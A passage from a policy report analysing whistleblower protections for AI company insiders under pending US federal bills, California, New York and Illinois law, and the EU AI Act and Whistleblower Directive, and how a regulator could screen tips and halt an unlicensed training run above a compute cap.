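Congress might preempt some of these state laws, replacing them with a national one. In June 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). One part combined transparency rules, outside verification and whistleblower protections. For three years, or longer if Congress extended the period, the draft would also have overridden state laws on how companies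 build AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could apply to the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that the draft was then split into separate bills so that each could go to the right committee. The rules on catastrophic risk went into the FRONTIER Act. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists no whistleblower section. This may be because Energy and Commerce has the FRONTIER Act, while Education and Workforce has the House whistleblower bill. Congress could therefore pass the safety rules and the override without the whistleblower protections.

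The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting duties on developers, and the summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws targeted. It would preserve generally applicable laws, so section 1102.5, section 740 and the Illinois Whistleblower Act should remain in force. An employee in California could then rely on section 1102.5 to report breaches of the FRONTIER Act itself, because that section also covers violations of federal law.

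SB 53's special protections would be less secure. The summary doesn't list whistleblowers among the subjects that states may not regulate, so a court might let those protections stand. But a developer could argue that the anonymous internal channel is a form of incident reporting. If the developer won, Congress would have abolished the channel without replacing it. The safety tester's protection for reporting a lawful but catastrophic danger might also depend on how the court interpreted the override. Congress could prevent this dispute by adding a sentence that preserves state whistleblower laws.

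Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's reworked version of the bill would override only weaker state laws. That would be safer for whistleblowers, although a court would still have to decide what makes one state's protection weaker than another's.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that Anthropic has sent members of Congress its own draft, which would require large developers to protect whistleblowers but override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic's earlier framework applied such rules only to developers that trained very large models and had either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research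 budget above $1 billion. If the bill keeps those limits, a well-funded newcomer below both could train a very large model before the bill protected its employees.

### The engineer's case under each measure

The table assumes that the engineer is an employee, works on training rather than safety, and reports to a government agency that the relevant law recognises. For each state law, it also assumes that she works in that state, and for each bill, that Congress has passed it in its current form.

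| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Protected today, without a cap? | Protected after a federal cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending | Only if she also reports weak security, an ignored danger or another federal violation | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act | Pending | No protection of its own | No protection of its own |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Probably not, because of her job | Probably not, because of her job |
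| California, section 1102.5 | In force | Only if the company also broke an existing law, such as SB 53's safety-plan rules | Yes |
| New York, section 740 | In force | Yes, if she reasonably believes the run is a substantial and specific danger or breaks a law | Yes, but she may have to tell her employer first |
| Illinois, Whistleblower Act | In force | Yes, if she believes in good faith that the run is a substantial and specific danger or breaks a law | Yes |

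A cap would therefore improve her position in all three states even if Congress passed no new whistleblower law, because the general statutes would automatically apply to it. The federal bill would matter most for contractors and for employees in states without such a statute.

If she works on safety, SB 53 would protect her today, provided she had reasonable cause to believe that the run posed a catastrophic risk. Once a cap took effect, she could rely on SB 53 when reporting the danger and on section 1102.5 when reporting the breach. Neither law would be much help to a self-employed contractor in California, who would have to wait for the federal bill to pass.

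### Proposals for broader coverage

The 22 groups that support the federal bill include the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project and the Center for Democracy & Technology. In their letter, the groups argue that insiders have often exposed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", and that the public needs such reports before a law exists. Sayidali and colleagues add that Congress wrote its financial whistleblower laws only after scandals, and should not wait for an AI disaster. Crowell & Moring note that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a House seat in November and has called for federal AI whistleblower protections.

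A broader law could also protect whistleblowers who report to a wider range of recipients. The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside organisations to assess their safety, with access to internal records at any time. An assessor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. An engineer might naturally confide in one of these assessors, who would understand her evidence and could check it against the logs. But the federal whistleblower bill doesn't list private assessors among its recipients, so she could lose her protection by doing so.

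Congress could also add a reward. The FRONTIER Act's penalty for defying an emergency order would be up to $10 million per violation per day. With a 10% chance of collection and a 20% share, just over five days of defiance would give an engineer with $2 million to lose enough reason to report. An engineer with $20 million to lose would need just over 50 days. But this penalty applies only after an official has issued an order, so the reward would go to someone who reported that a company was defying the order, not to the person who first revealed the run.

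## Whistleblower protection under the EU AI Act

A single EU whistleblower law covers many industries, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU AI Act. An engineer who reports a breach can therefore claim protection without a separate AI law. The Act doesn't limit the size of a training run, but she could report her employer for failing to tell regulators about one.

### How the AI Act brings in the Whistleblower Directive

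*Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum standards that every EU member state must write into its own law. It covers breaches of EU law in listed fields, including product safety, financial services, nuclear safety and data protection. Article 87 of the AI Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*) applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them, although legislators did not add the Act to the Directive's list.

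Article 87 took effect on August 2, 2026, the Act's general starting date, because it is not among the exceptions listed in SpringLex's *Article 113 Entry into force and application*. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments from July, did not change this date, but it postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, to December 2027 or August 2028. An employee who reports today that such a system lacks the required safeguards may therefore not be reporting a breach. The duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them.

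According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Commission, the EU's executive body, warned that the Directive's protection would not automatically cover people who reported before August 2026. AIWI disagreed in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), arguing that the Directive already covered the AI Act because the Act is a product-safety law.

### Whom the Directive protects

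The Directive protects people who learn of a breach through their work. It covers employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, trainees, job applicants and former staff, as well as people who work for the company's contractors and suppliers. A technician at a cloud company would be protected if she reported a customer's violation, whereas the special protections in California's SB 53 would not cover her. A local resident who notices new power lines would not qualify under the Directive, because she didn't learn of them through her work. The Directive also forbids retaliation against the whistleblower's colleagues and relatives.

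The Directive's protection has a gap for company lawyers, who are among the few people likely to know whether the company has notified regulators. The Directive leaves national rules on legal privilege in force, and those rules may stop lawyers from reporting a failure to notify.

To be protected, a whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that it concerns a breach the Directive covers. She keeps her protection even if she turns out to be wrong, but member states must penalise people who knowingly report false information. She can also report a breach that has not happened yet but very likely will.

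The Directive also covers conduct that technically complies with a rule but defeats its purpose. For example, if a company split one training run between two subsidiaries to keep each under a compute threshold, an employee could report the arrangement even if a loophole made it legal.

### Where she can report, and when she can go public

Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and give feedback within about three months. Governments must encourage people to use these channels first when the company can fix the problem and the whistleblower sees no risk of retaliation, but she may go straight to a public authority. That option suits the engineer's case better than New York's section 740, which normally requires her to try her employer first.

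National authorities have three months to give feedback on a report, or six in justified cases. A report to an EU body counts the same as one to a national authority.

The Directive also protects some people who go to the press or publish the information themselves, which American whistleblower laws rarely do. A whistleblower can go public if she has reported to an authority and it has not taken appropriate action within the time allowed. She can go public immediately if she reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She can also do so if she reasonably believes that an authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, perhaps because someone may destroy the evidence or officials are colluding with the company.

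A company that hides a training run may well destroy evidence, so the engineer would have an argument for going public at once, but she would bear the risk that a court disagreed. She must also reasonably believe that the information she discloses is necessary to reveal the breach. Disclosing the run's total compute would probably meet that test, but describing the training method probably would not.

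### Proving retaliation

An employee who sues under the Directive has to show that she made a report and then suffered a detriment, such as dismissal. The court must presume that the report caused the detriment, and the employer must prove that it had justified grounds. Trevor Murray, the UBS analyst, had to persuade an American jury that his report had contributed to his dismissal, which he would not have had to prove under the Directive. But American law requires the employer's proof to be "clear and convincing" and the Directive doesn't, so an employer with a plausible reason might find it easier to win under the Directive.

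The Directive forbids retaliation, including transferring a whistleblower's duties, giving her a bad reference and blacklisting her across an industry. Courts must be able to order temporary relief while a case continues, and national law must provide full compensation.

### Confidentiality clauses

No contract can waive these rights, and an employer cannot force a whistleblower into arbitration through an agreement signed before the dispute. She is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a trade secret if she reasonably believes the disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach. The American immunity described earlier doesn't expressly cover claims for breach of contract, so the European rule is safer for someone who has signed a broad secrecy agreement.

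The protection also covers how a whistleblower obtained the information, unless she committed a separate crime to get it. An engineer who copied logs she was allowed to read would usually be protected. If she broke into a colleague's account to find them, she could face prosecution under national criminal law.

### No reward

Neither the AI Act nor the Directive requires anyone to pay whistleblowers. Member states may offer financial and psychological support during legal proceedings, and the Directive does not prohibit them from adding a reward.

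Without a reward, an engineer will report only if her conscience matters more to her than her expected loss. If punishment would cost her $2 million, and European protection reduced her risk of punishment from 50% to 10%, her expected loss would fall from $1 million to $200,000.

The Act's fines are large enough to pay for rewards. For a developer with annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine of 3% would be €600 million. If a whistleblower were entitled to 20% of the fine and the chance of collecting it were 10%, the expected reward would be €12 million. But the Commission imposes these fines, so a national government that wanted to reward whistleblowers would have to use other funds.

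### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, opened a whistleblower channel in November 2025. AIWI, which advised on its policies, calls it the first in the world specifically for AI.

An insider can report anonymously in any EU language and attach documents, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Officials leave questions in a secure inbox, where she can answer them and follow her case. These questions matter because a first report about a training run will often omit something investigators need, such as the location of the cluster.

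According to AIWI, three staff members receive all the reports, and they need the whistleblower's consent before sharing identifying information with outsiders. The documents in a report could still identify her. If only five people had access to a training log, the company could narrow its search to those five as soon as officials asked about the log.

The AI Office has a separate complaints tool for the public, which requires a name and contact details, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*. A whistleblower who uses it by mistake could lose her anonymity.

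The Commission's description of the whistleblower tool gives no figures on its use, so the tool's value is hard to judge. The number of reports that led to an investigation would be more useful than the total, since many reports could be vague or concern matters outside the AI Office's powers. AIWI considers the confidentiality rules promising but acknowledges that nobody has yet shown how well they work in practice.

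### What an insider could report today

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue in this notice that the model is an exception and poses no such risk.

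The run in the engineer's case is 50 times the threshold. On the 100,000-chip cluster, it would pass 10^25 FLOP on about day 3, so the company would have to notify the Commission by about day 17. The run would reach the hypothetical cap of 10^26 FLOP 12 days later. The deadline could come much sooner, because the company would know the planned size in advance. If it approved the plan a month before training started, the notice would be due about two weeks before the run.

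An engineer who knew that the company had sent no notice could therefore report a breach before nearly all of the training had taken place. She might have trouble finding out whether it had sent one, just as she might not know about a licence. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but a model's absence from the list is only weak evidence that the company sent no notice, because officials may not have added the model yet or may be protecting confidential information.

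Unlike a prohibited training run, this breach is one the company can fix by sending the notice. It can then carry on training, as long as it meets the Act's other duties. The engineer's report would reveal that the company had kept the training secret from the Commission, not that the training itself was illegal, as it would be under a cap.

The report could still be useful, because the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even without a formal notification. Since August 2026 it has also been able to demand information, access a model for testing and require the developer to reduce risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can fine the developer or have the model taken off the market. None of these powers expressly lets it stop training, although a developer might pause training while answering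 the Commission's questions.

Insiders can also report breaches of the other duties on developers of the largest models. In a guide for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity.

### Models that a company never releases

A company caught hiding a training run could argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to it. The Act regulates only models that a developer places on the EU market and excludes research and development before then, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. If the company planned to use the model only to speed up its own research, it might claim it had nothing to notify.

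The duty to notify supports the opposite view, because it applies when a developer learns that a model *will* reach the threshold, usually long before release. The European Commission likewise says the duty arises when providers know they are developing one of the most advanced models. These arguments are strongest for a model that the company intends to sell. If the company intends to use the model only internally, the exclusion could well defeat the case against the company. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether the Directive would protect reports about risks that come only from internal use.

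The engineer's protection depends on whether she had reasonable grounds to think the Act applied. A plan to release the model in Europe would help her considerably, even if the company later dropped the plan.

### The engineer in Paris

Suppose the engineer works in Paris for a developer that intends to sell the model in Europe. The company sends no notice, and she reports it through the AI Office's tool on day 18. The AI Office's promised response times would produce roughly this schedule.

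| Day of the run | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 | The run passes 10^25 FLOP |
| 17 | Latest deadline for the company's notice |
| 18 | The engineer reports |
| About 28 | The AI Office confirms receipt |
| About 37 | It tells her whether it can handle the case |
| About 109 | It gives her feedback within the usual three months |
| 145 | The run finishes |
| About 200 | It gives her feedback if it takes the full six months |

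If the AI Office had taken no appropriate action by day 109, she could probably go public with 36 days of training left. If it had justified taking six months to reply, the run would end before that deadline, so to go public in time she would have to rely on one of the grounds for doing so immediately. These deadlines apply only to replying to her, and officials could begin investigating the day her report arrived.

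If the company identified and dismissed her, she could sue in France and rely on the presumption of retaliation. She would keep that protection even if she had first reported anonymously. She could also seek help from the Défenseur des droits, a French public authority that supports whistleblowers.

If the EU added a compute cap to the AI Act, Article 87 would automatically protect people who reported breaches of it. A cap in a separate EU law would need its own provision applying the EU Whistleblower Directive, unless it fell within a field the Directive lists. If France alone imposed a cap, a whistleblower would have to rely on French law, because the Directive covers only reports about breaches of EU law.

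### The engineer in San Francisco

The Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An engineer in San Francisco could therefore use the AI Office's tool to report that her employer had failed to notify the Commission about a model it planned to sell in Europe. The Act would not cover a secret internal model merely because the developer sold older models in the EU.

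An engineer who works in California under a Californian contract would have little protection if her employer found out that she had reported it. Koivula and Koch explain that the EU Whistleblower Directive applies only where EU law governs the working relationship, so it would not cover her. Citizenship makes no difference, so the Directive would protect an American working in Paris but not a French engineer in San Francisco.

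American law would not protect a California employee who reported a breach of the EU AI Act to EU regulators. California's general whistleblower law covers breaches of state and federal law, not EU law. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets does not cover disclosures to foreign regulators, so her employer could sue her for sending them training logs.

She would be safer reporting a related American violation to an American authority. If the company had also broken the safety plan that SB 53 requires, she could tell California's Attorney General. If it had misled its shareholders, she could go to the SEC. According to AIWI, she would not automatically lose the SEC's protection by also reporting to the AI Office. An anonymous report to the AI Office might still be worthwhile, because an employer can't punish someone it can't identify.

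The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers whistleblowers a weaker safeguard. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they meet the Act's duties, and the European Commission says most of the relevant developers have signed it. Its chapter on safety and security gives examples of a healthy attitude to risk inside a company, including telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against people who give authorities information about systemic risks from its models.

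The Code doesn't limit these examples to staff in Europe. But a company makes its commitments to the Commission, so an employee dismissed in California would struggle to enforce them in court. Because the Code presents non-retaliation as one example among several, a company could also argue that it had promoted a healthy attitude to risk in other ways. A missed notice might not count as information about systemic risk unless the engineer could connect it to a danger from the model.

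### Differences between member states

Member states had until December 2021 to put the Directive into national law. All of them had formally done so by July 2025, according to Koivula and Koch. In a 2024 report, the Commission found that several had defined the covered breaches or the protection against retaliation too narrowly. Member states can also decide whether their authorities must accept anonymous reports, and they have set different conditions for going public.

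Several American AI companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, but Ireland had not designated a body to receive reports about AI when Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, before August 2026. An employee there could report through the AI Office's tool, but she would still need an Irish court to protect her if her employer retaliated.

Some national whistleblower laws may also list the EU laws they cover without including the AI Act. An employee dismissed in such a country for reporting a violation of the Act could argue that Article 87 protects her anyway, because the Act is an EU regulation and binds companies directly. Her employer could answer that Article 87 refers to a directive, which binds governments and gives her no claim against a private company. A government could remove this doubt by adding one line to its law.

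### Military and national-security systems

The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, even if a private company builds them. An engineer working on such a system could not report a breach of the Act, because the company would have no duty under it. If the company also sold the same technology to ordinary customers, its purpose would no longer be exclusively military, and the Act could apply to the civilian version.

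The Directive leaves national security to the member states and does not override laws on classified information. If a government classified the training logs, the engineer could face prosecution for sending them to the AI Office, even if the run also broke a civilian rule.

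## What happens between a tip and a halted training run

The engineer's report can stop the training run only if officials act before the run ends, however well the law protects or pays her. Suppose Congress has passed the 10^26 FLOP cap and put the Commerce Department in charge of it. She sends her report on day 30, just after the run passes the limit, with 115 days of training left. Officials then have to take the report through five stages.

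| Stage | Legal power needed | Skill needed | Who has something similar today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Power to keep her identity secret | Running a secure inbox | SEC, EU AI Office |
| Screening | Access to other agencies' records | Telling a plausible training run from an impossible one | SEC, for finance only |
| Questioning | Legal protection for what she hands over | Knowing which logs exist and what they show | EU AI Office |
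| Confirmation | Subpoenas, inspections or search warrants | Reading training logs and chip records | FBI and Commerce for the powers, national laboratories for the skill |
| Stop order | An emergency order that courts will enforce | Pausing a run and securing every copy of the model | Federal courts, if a law gives them grounds |

No American agency can do all of this for AI training. The Commerce Department can demand records in export cases, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested advanced models, but only with the developers' agreement. The FBI can search a data centre, but a judge must first find probable cause of a crime, so the law setting the cap would have to make unlicensed training a criminal offence. The Energy Department's laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers and employ people who could read the engineer's logs, but they don't police private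 companies. The law could let Commerce borrow those people, which would be much faster than hiring its own.

### How the SEC screens tips

The SEC has more experience with the early stages of this process than any AI regulator. It received about 26,000 whistleblower tips in the fiscal year ending September 2026, according to National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). Two people have inflated its annual totals by sending thousands of tips each year.

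| Fiscal year | Whistleblower tips | From the two people | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | Nearly 7,000 | About 11,400 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | Over 14,000 | Just under 11,000 |
| 2025 | About 27,000 | About 12,000 | About 15,000 |

Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program* concluded from the first two years that ordinary reporting had levelled off, because the SEC had already received 12,322 tips in 2022. It also warned that the two senders were diverting staff from real fraud. Ordinary tips then rose more than a third in 2025, while the total rose only 8%. No similar breakdown for 2026 had appeared by early December.

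The office that screens these tips also handles investor complaints and referrals from other agencies. The SEC (2026) reported a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in fiscal 2025. In a letter to Senator Grassley, the SEC (2024) listed 22 lawyers, three accountants and three market specialists in that office, besides supervisors and support staff. If those 28 people split the 2025 volume equally, each would handle about eight items every working day. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *The SEC Can Further Strengthen the Tips Complaints and Referrals Program* (2021) describes two rounds of screening, with three full-time staff on the first and 13 full-time and two part-time staff on the second.

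Very few tips lead to a case. The SEC doesn't publish the share, but it filed 235 stand-alone enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, less than 1% of the number of tips it received that year. The comparison is rough because many cases start without a whistleblower, several tips can contribute to one case, and most cases stem from earlier years' tips. Investigations also often end without a case. The SEC (2026) closed 1,095 matters in fiscal 2025 after looking into possible violations, more than three for every stand-alone action it filed.

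More tips don't necessarily produce more enforcement. Total SEC enforcement actions fell from 784 in fiscal 2023 to 348 in fiscal 2026, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026), while tips rose by about 40%. The agency's current leaders say they chose to bring fewer, more serious cases. A future Commerce Secretary could likewise choose to bring fewer cases over violations of a compute cap, even if many engineers reported them.

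### Finding five real reports among a thousand

Suppose the new authority receives 1,000 tips a year, and five of them describe real violations. Its screeners catch 90% of the real ones and wrongly pass 5% of the rest. On average, they forward 4.5 real tips (0.9 × 5) and about 50 mistaken or false ones (0.05 × 995). Only about 8% of these 54 tips are real, even though the screeners are right about 95% of the time.

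Ordering a halt on that evidence would stop about 11 innocent companies for every guilty one. At the price assumed earlier, leaving a 100,000-chip cluster idle costs $4.8 million a day. Officials need more evidence. Under a compute cap, they can use chip sales records and electricity bills to check whether the cluster exists and runs at full power. They can use computing records, such as training logs and the chips' own activity counters, to check what it has done.

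The next table adds two checks, using assumed rates for each. Chip and power records support 80% of the real reports and 10% of the others. Computing records then confirm 95% of the remaining real reports and 1% of the remaining others.

| After this check | Real reports left | Other reports left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 995 | 0.5% |
| First screening | 4.5 | About 50 | 8% |
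| Chip and power records | 3.6 | About 5 | 42% |
| Computing records | 3.4 | 0.05 | 99% |

The 10% figure may be too optimistic. Power records can easily expose a false tip about a nonexistent cluster, but they can't distinguish a licensed training run from an unlicensed one. If most false tips concerned real clusters, and the records seemed to support half of them, only 13% of the reports that passed that check would be real. The checks may also fail together, since a hostile tipster could read about a company's new data centre and invent a tip that fits it.

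The authority also loses about 1.6 of the five real violations during this process. When a report fails a check, officials should ask the whistleblower about the mismatch before they close the file, because she may, for example, have named the wrong building. They could also investigate a random sample of rejected tips each year to learn how many real ones the screeners miss.

### Questioning and confirmation

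A good witness saves investigators a lot of time. In one case the SEC describes, a whistleblower explained complicated transactions between many entities, named witnesses and documents, and helped staff draft subpoenas. The SEC granted an award but paid nothing at the time because it had not yet collected any money from the offender.

The engineer could help in similar ways. Officials would want to know where the cluster is, what the company calls the job in its records, who approved it and how soon the system deletes old logs. Someone who has trained large models should question her, because a lawyer may not know which answers are odd. Officials also need to reach her quickly. The SEC's whistleblower office typically returns calls within three business days, and in three days this cluster performs about 10^25 FLOP.

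Officials should next get records from the power company, the chip supplier or the cloud provider, under a legal order that forbids these firms to warn the developer. These records give only a range for the total computation used. On day 30, 100,000 chips would have performed about 1.04×10^26 FLOP at the assumed speed, just over the cap. At half that speed, the total would be 5.2×10^25 FLOP, well under it. Outside records alone therefore could not prove a breach until about day 58, when the total would exceed the cap even at the lower speed. The training logs could show immediately whether the developer had broken the cap, so officials need the power to enter the site and copy them without notice.

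### Why a fine comes too late

SEC investigations are rarely as fast as a training run. The agency says fraud cases often take two years or more. In The Wealth Advisor's *The Largest SEC Whistleblower Award in History*, a lawyer for whistleblowers puts the average at two to four years, and Financial Advisor's *Tips and Claims* reports that some last five. In one of the faster cases, described in the SEC's *Annual Report 2013*, the agency brought an enforcement action less than six months after the tip and later awarded the whistleblower more than $14 million.

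The award takes longer still. After the 90 days for applications, SEC lawyers collect statements from the investigators, a separate group of staff proposes an amount, and the whistleblower can contest it before the commissioners decide. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program Improved With More Work Ahead, IG Says* (2022) reports the Inspector General's finding that people waited more than a year on average for a final decision after their information led to a successful case. Before late 2019 the average was nearly four years. If the investigation took two years, the engineer would receive her award more than three years after her tip.

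Applied to a report on day 30, different speeds would give these results.

| Time from report to order | Day of the order | Compute used by then |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 44 | 1.5×10^26 FLOP |
| 60 days, the chip bill's limit for a first review | 90 | 3.1×10^26 FLOP |
| Six months | About 210 | 5×10^26 FLOP (the run ended on day 145) |
| Two years | About 760 | 5×10^26 FLOP |

A fine punishes a completed breach, so the government has to prove its case and the developer has time to defend itself. Meanwhile, the developer finishes the model and can use it to earn the money for the fine. An emergency order restricts what the developer does next, and it can be issued on weaker evidence because it is temporary and a full hearing follows.

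The SEC, for example, can suspend trading in a company's shares for up to ten business days without going to court. It did so 13 times in fiscal 2026 over suspected manipulation of shares in Asia-based companies (SEC, 2026). An agency whose investigations take years can therefore still act within days if Congress has given it a separate power to do so.

Safety law offers two models for the new authority. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order miners out on the spot. If an employer refuses to stop dangerous work, OSHA has to ask a federal court to intervene. A judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. The agency must also show that immediate and irreparable harm is likely, and a developer could answer that its half-trained model has harmed nobody.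 Congress could remove that argument by making an unlicensed run above the cap sufficient grounds for an order.

The direct power is faster but easier to abuse, especially by officials who favour one developer over another. A reasonable compromise would let the authority halt a run for seven days on its own decision and require a judge's approval for anything longer. If p is the chance that the report is true, H the harm that the pause would prevent and C its cost to an innocent company, the pause is worthwhile when

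p·H > (1 − p)·C

For a seven-day pause, C is about $34 million in idle chips. H would have to exceed about $370 million after only the first screening, where p is 8%, and about $46 million after the check of chip and power records, where p is 42%. Anyone who thinks a prohibited run could cause a catastrophe should accept a pause at either stage, but someone who regards the cap as a precaution may want to see the logs first.

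Training software regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model, so an innocent company ordered to pause can later restart from the latest one and lose little besides time. But a guilty company could copy a checkpoint to another cluster and continue training there. The order should therefore forbid copying as well as training, and officials should seal the stored checkpoints and preserve the logs. The authority also needs a daily penalty for disobeying the order, like those in the AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act.

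### Penalties for lying

False reports do more damage when orders to halt training come quickly. In *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (2021), Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo model an employee who can report a real fraud or invent one. A court judges the accusation, sometimes wrongly, and she can be punished in a second case if she appears to have lied. They find that rewards, penalties for lying and the standard of proof have to be set together. Where retaliation is severe, honest people need larger rewards, and larger rewards require tougher penalties for liars. If courts make too many mistakes, no combination works well.

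In the earlier example of a $20 million award, a liar could expect to gain $200,000. If she had a 10% chance of being convicted of lying, the penalty would have to hurt her as much as losing $2 million to offset that gain. For an honest engineer with a 1% risk of wrongful conviction, the same penalty would mean an expected loss of $20,000, which is small beside the $1 million she already expects to lose. At a 10% risk, the expected loss would be $200,000, and some honest people would stay silent. The law should therefore punish only deliberate lies, and the authority should say so on its reporting page.

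A person must sign a declaration under penalty of perjury to qualify for an SEC award, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions*. The SEC can also permanently bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous award claims, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025. Neither measure does much to deter false tips from someone who doesn't want an award and writes from an untraceable account.

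### Responding without exposing the source

In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) study how an authority should respond to reports it can't verify when the offender can punish whoever sent them. If the authority acts only when somebody reports, the offender can infer from its action that somebody did. The threat of punishment then becomes credible, and people stop reporting. Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose that the authority sometimes act without a report and not always act when one arrives, so that its response reveals less about whether anyone reported.

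Suppose a developer with a secret training run thinks there is a 10% chance that one of its staff has reported it. If inspectors visit only after a report, their arrival raises that estimate to 100%. If they visit every reported developer and 20% of the others, their arrival raises it to about 36%. If they visit 50% of the others instead of 20%, it rises to only 18%.

With ten developers, visiting half of the unreported ones each quarter would mean about 20 extra inspections a year. These would be expensive and innocent companies would resent them, but they would also serve as the random checks suggested earlier. The remedy also involves sometimes ignoring a report, which is better suited to petty corruption than to a compute cap, where a single missed run could be the one that matters. Inspectors can also base the stop order on logs they found themselves, so that the company's lawyers never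 see the tip. The paper suggests that authorities first get people to report, and only then increase enforcement, without letting each action reveal any more about who reported.

### Tips from rivals and from machines

A competitor could gain from a false report even without an award, because a week's pause would cost its rival $34 million and might make it lose a lead in the market. Officials still should not reject every tip from a competitor, since a company may hear about a real secret run from someone it interviews for a job. They could instead ask each sender who employs her and how she knows, and check outside records before ordering a halt. The accused company should get a hearing within days. These checks would slow the response to true reports, and might alert a guilty developer if a supplier ignores the secrecy order.

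AI could multiply the problem that two people already cause at the SEC. If somebody used a language model to add 10,000 varied, plausible tips to the thousand in the example, and screeners still passed 5% of the false ones, about 550 false reports would go forward with the 4.5 real ones. Real reports would fall from 8% to 0.8% of those that go forward. At two hours per tip, about 11 people would need a year to do the first screening of the extra tips. AI agents that report their own suspicions could also add to the number of tips, even if nobody intended harm.

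Jarvis (2026), in *SEC, CFTC Whistleblower Awards Rebound From 2025 Lows*, reports that whistleblower lawyers see AI causing a surge of tips, some of which may lead to "compelling" cases. The total number of tips to the SEC did not rise in 2026, so any surge is either recent or hidden by a fall in other tips. The agency has set up an Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics, whose tools look for anomalies and speed up document review. Similar software could group near-identical tips, but a clever sender could learn to vary the wording enough to avoid being grouped.

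A stronger defence is to review tips from verified insiders first. A lawyer or a trusted nonprofit could check the engineer's employment and vouch for her without giving officials her name. This takes money and time, and it adds one more person who could expose her. A technician who can't find a lawyer should still have a slower route, because accepting only verified tips would shut out some of the witnesses who have the least to lose.

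### Keeping technical evidence safe

The engineer's evidence could be valuable to a thief. Training code might save a competitor months of work, and safety-test results could reveal how to get a model to help with a weapon. Government systems can be hacked too. In 2016, hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and took unpublished company announcements, which traders used to make illegal profits.

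The simplest safeguard is to collect less information. A first report needs the location of the cluster, the number of chips, the start date, and the number of model parameters and training tokens. Officials can work out the size of the run from the last two figures, which don't reveal how the company trains its models. The reporting form should include an instruction not to send code, model files or dangerous test results. But a bare list of figures is easier to invent, so officials would depend more on later checks.

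She could also send a digital fingerprint of a log, a short code that software calculates from the file and that changes if anyone alters a single character. Officials could later compare it with the fingerprint of the company's copy. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the training method, but officials can't use it to recover a log the company has deleted, and her employer's security software might detect her creating it.

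Inspectors could read the full logs on the company's premises or in a secure government room with no internet connection, and record everyone who opens a file. Few people have the skill to read such logs, and many of them work for competing developers or hope to. The authority would need to bar its experts from joining a rival for a year or two after a case, and pay them enough to accept that.

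## Secret projects run by governments or in other countries

In the engineer's case, the authority enforces the cap against a private company, on behalf of a government that wants it obeyed. If a government does the prohibited training run itself, the officials who receive her report may answer to the people she is reporting. The government can classify the project, which makes it a crime to describe it to most outsiders. If she sues over retaliation, the government's lawyers can ask the court to exclude secret evidence, and she may have no realistic case if the government controls the courts. The cap must also apply to public bodies, and a rule written for companies could leave out a military laboratory, much as the EU AI Act leaves out systems used exclusively for national security.

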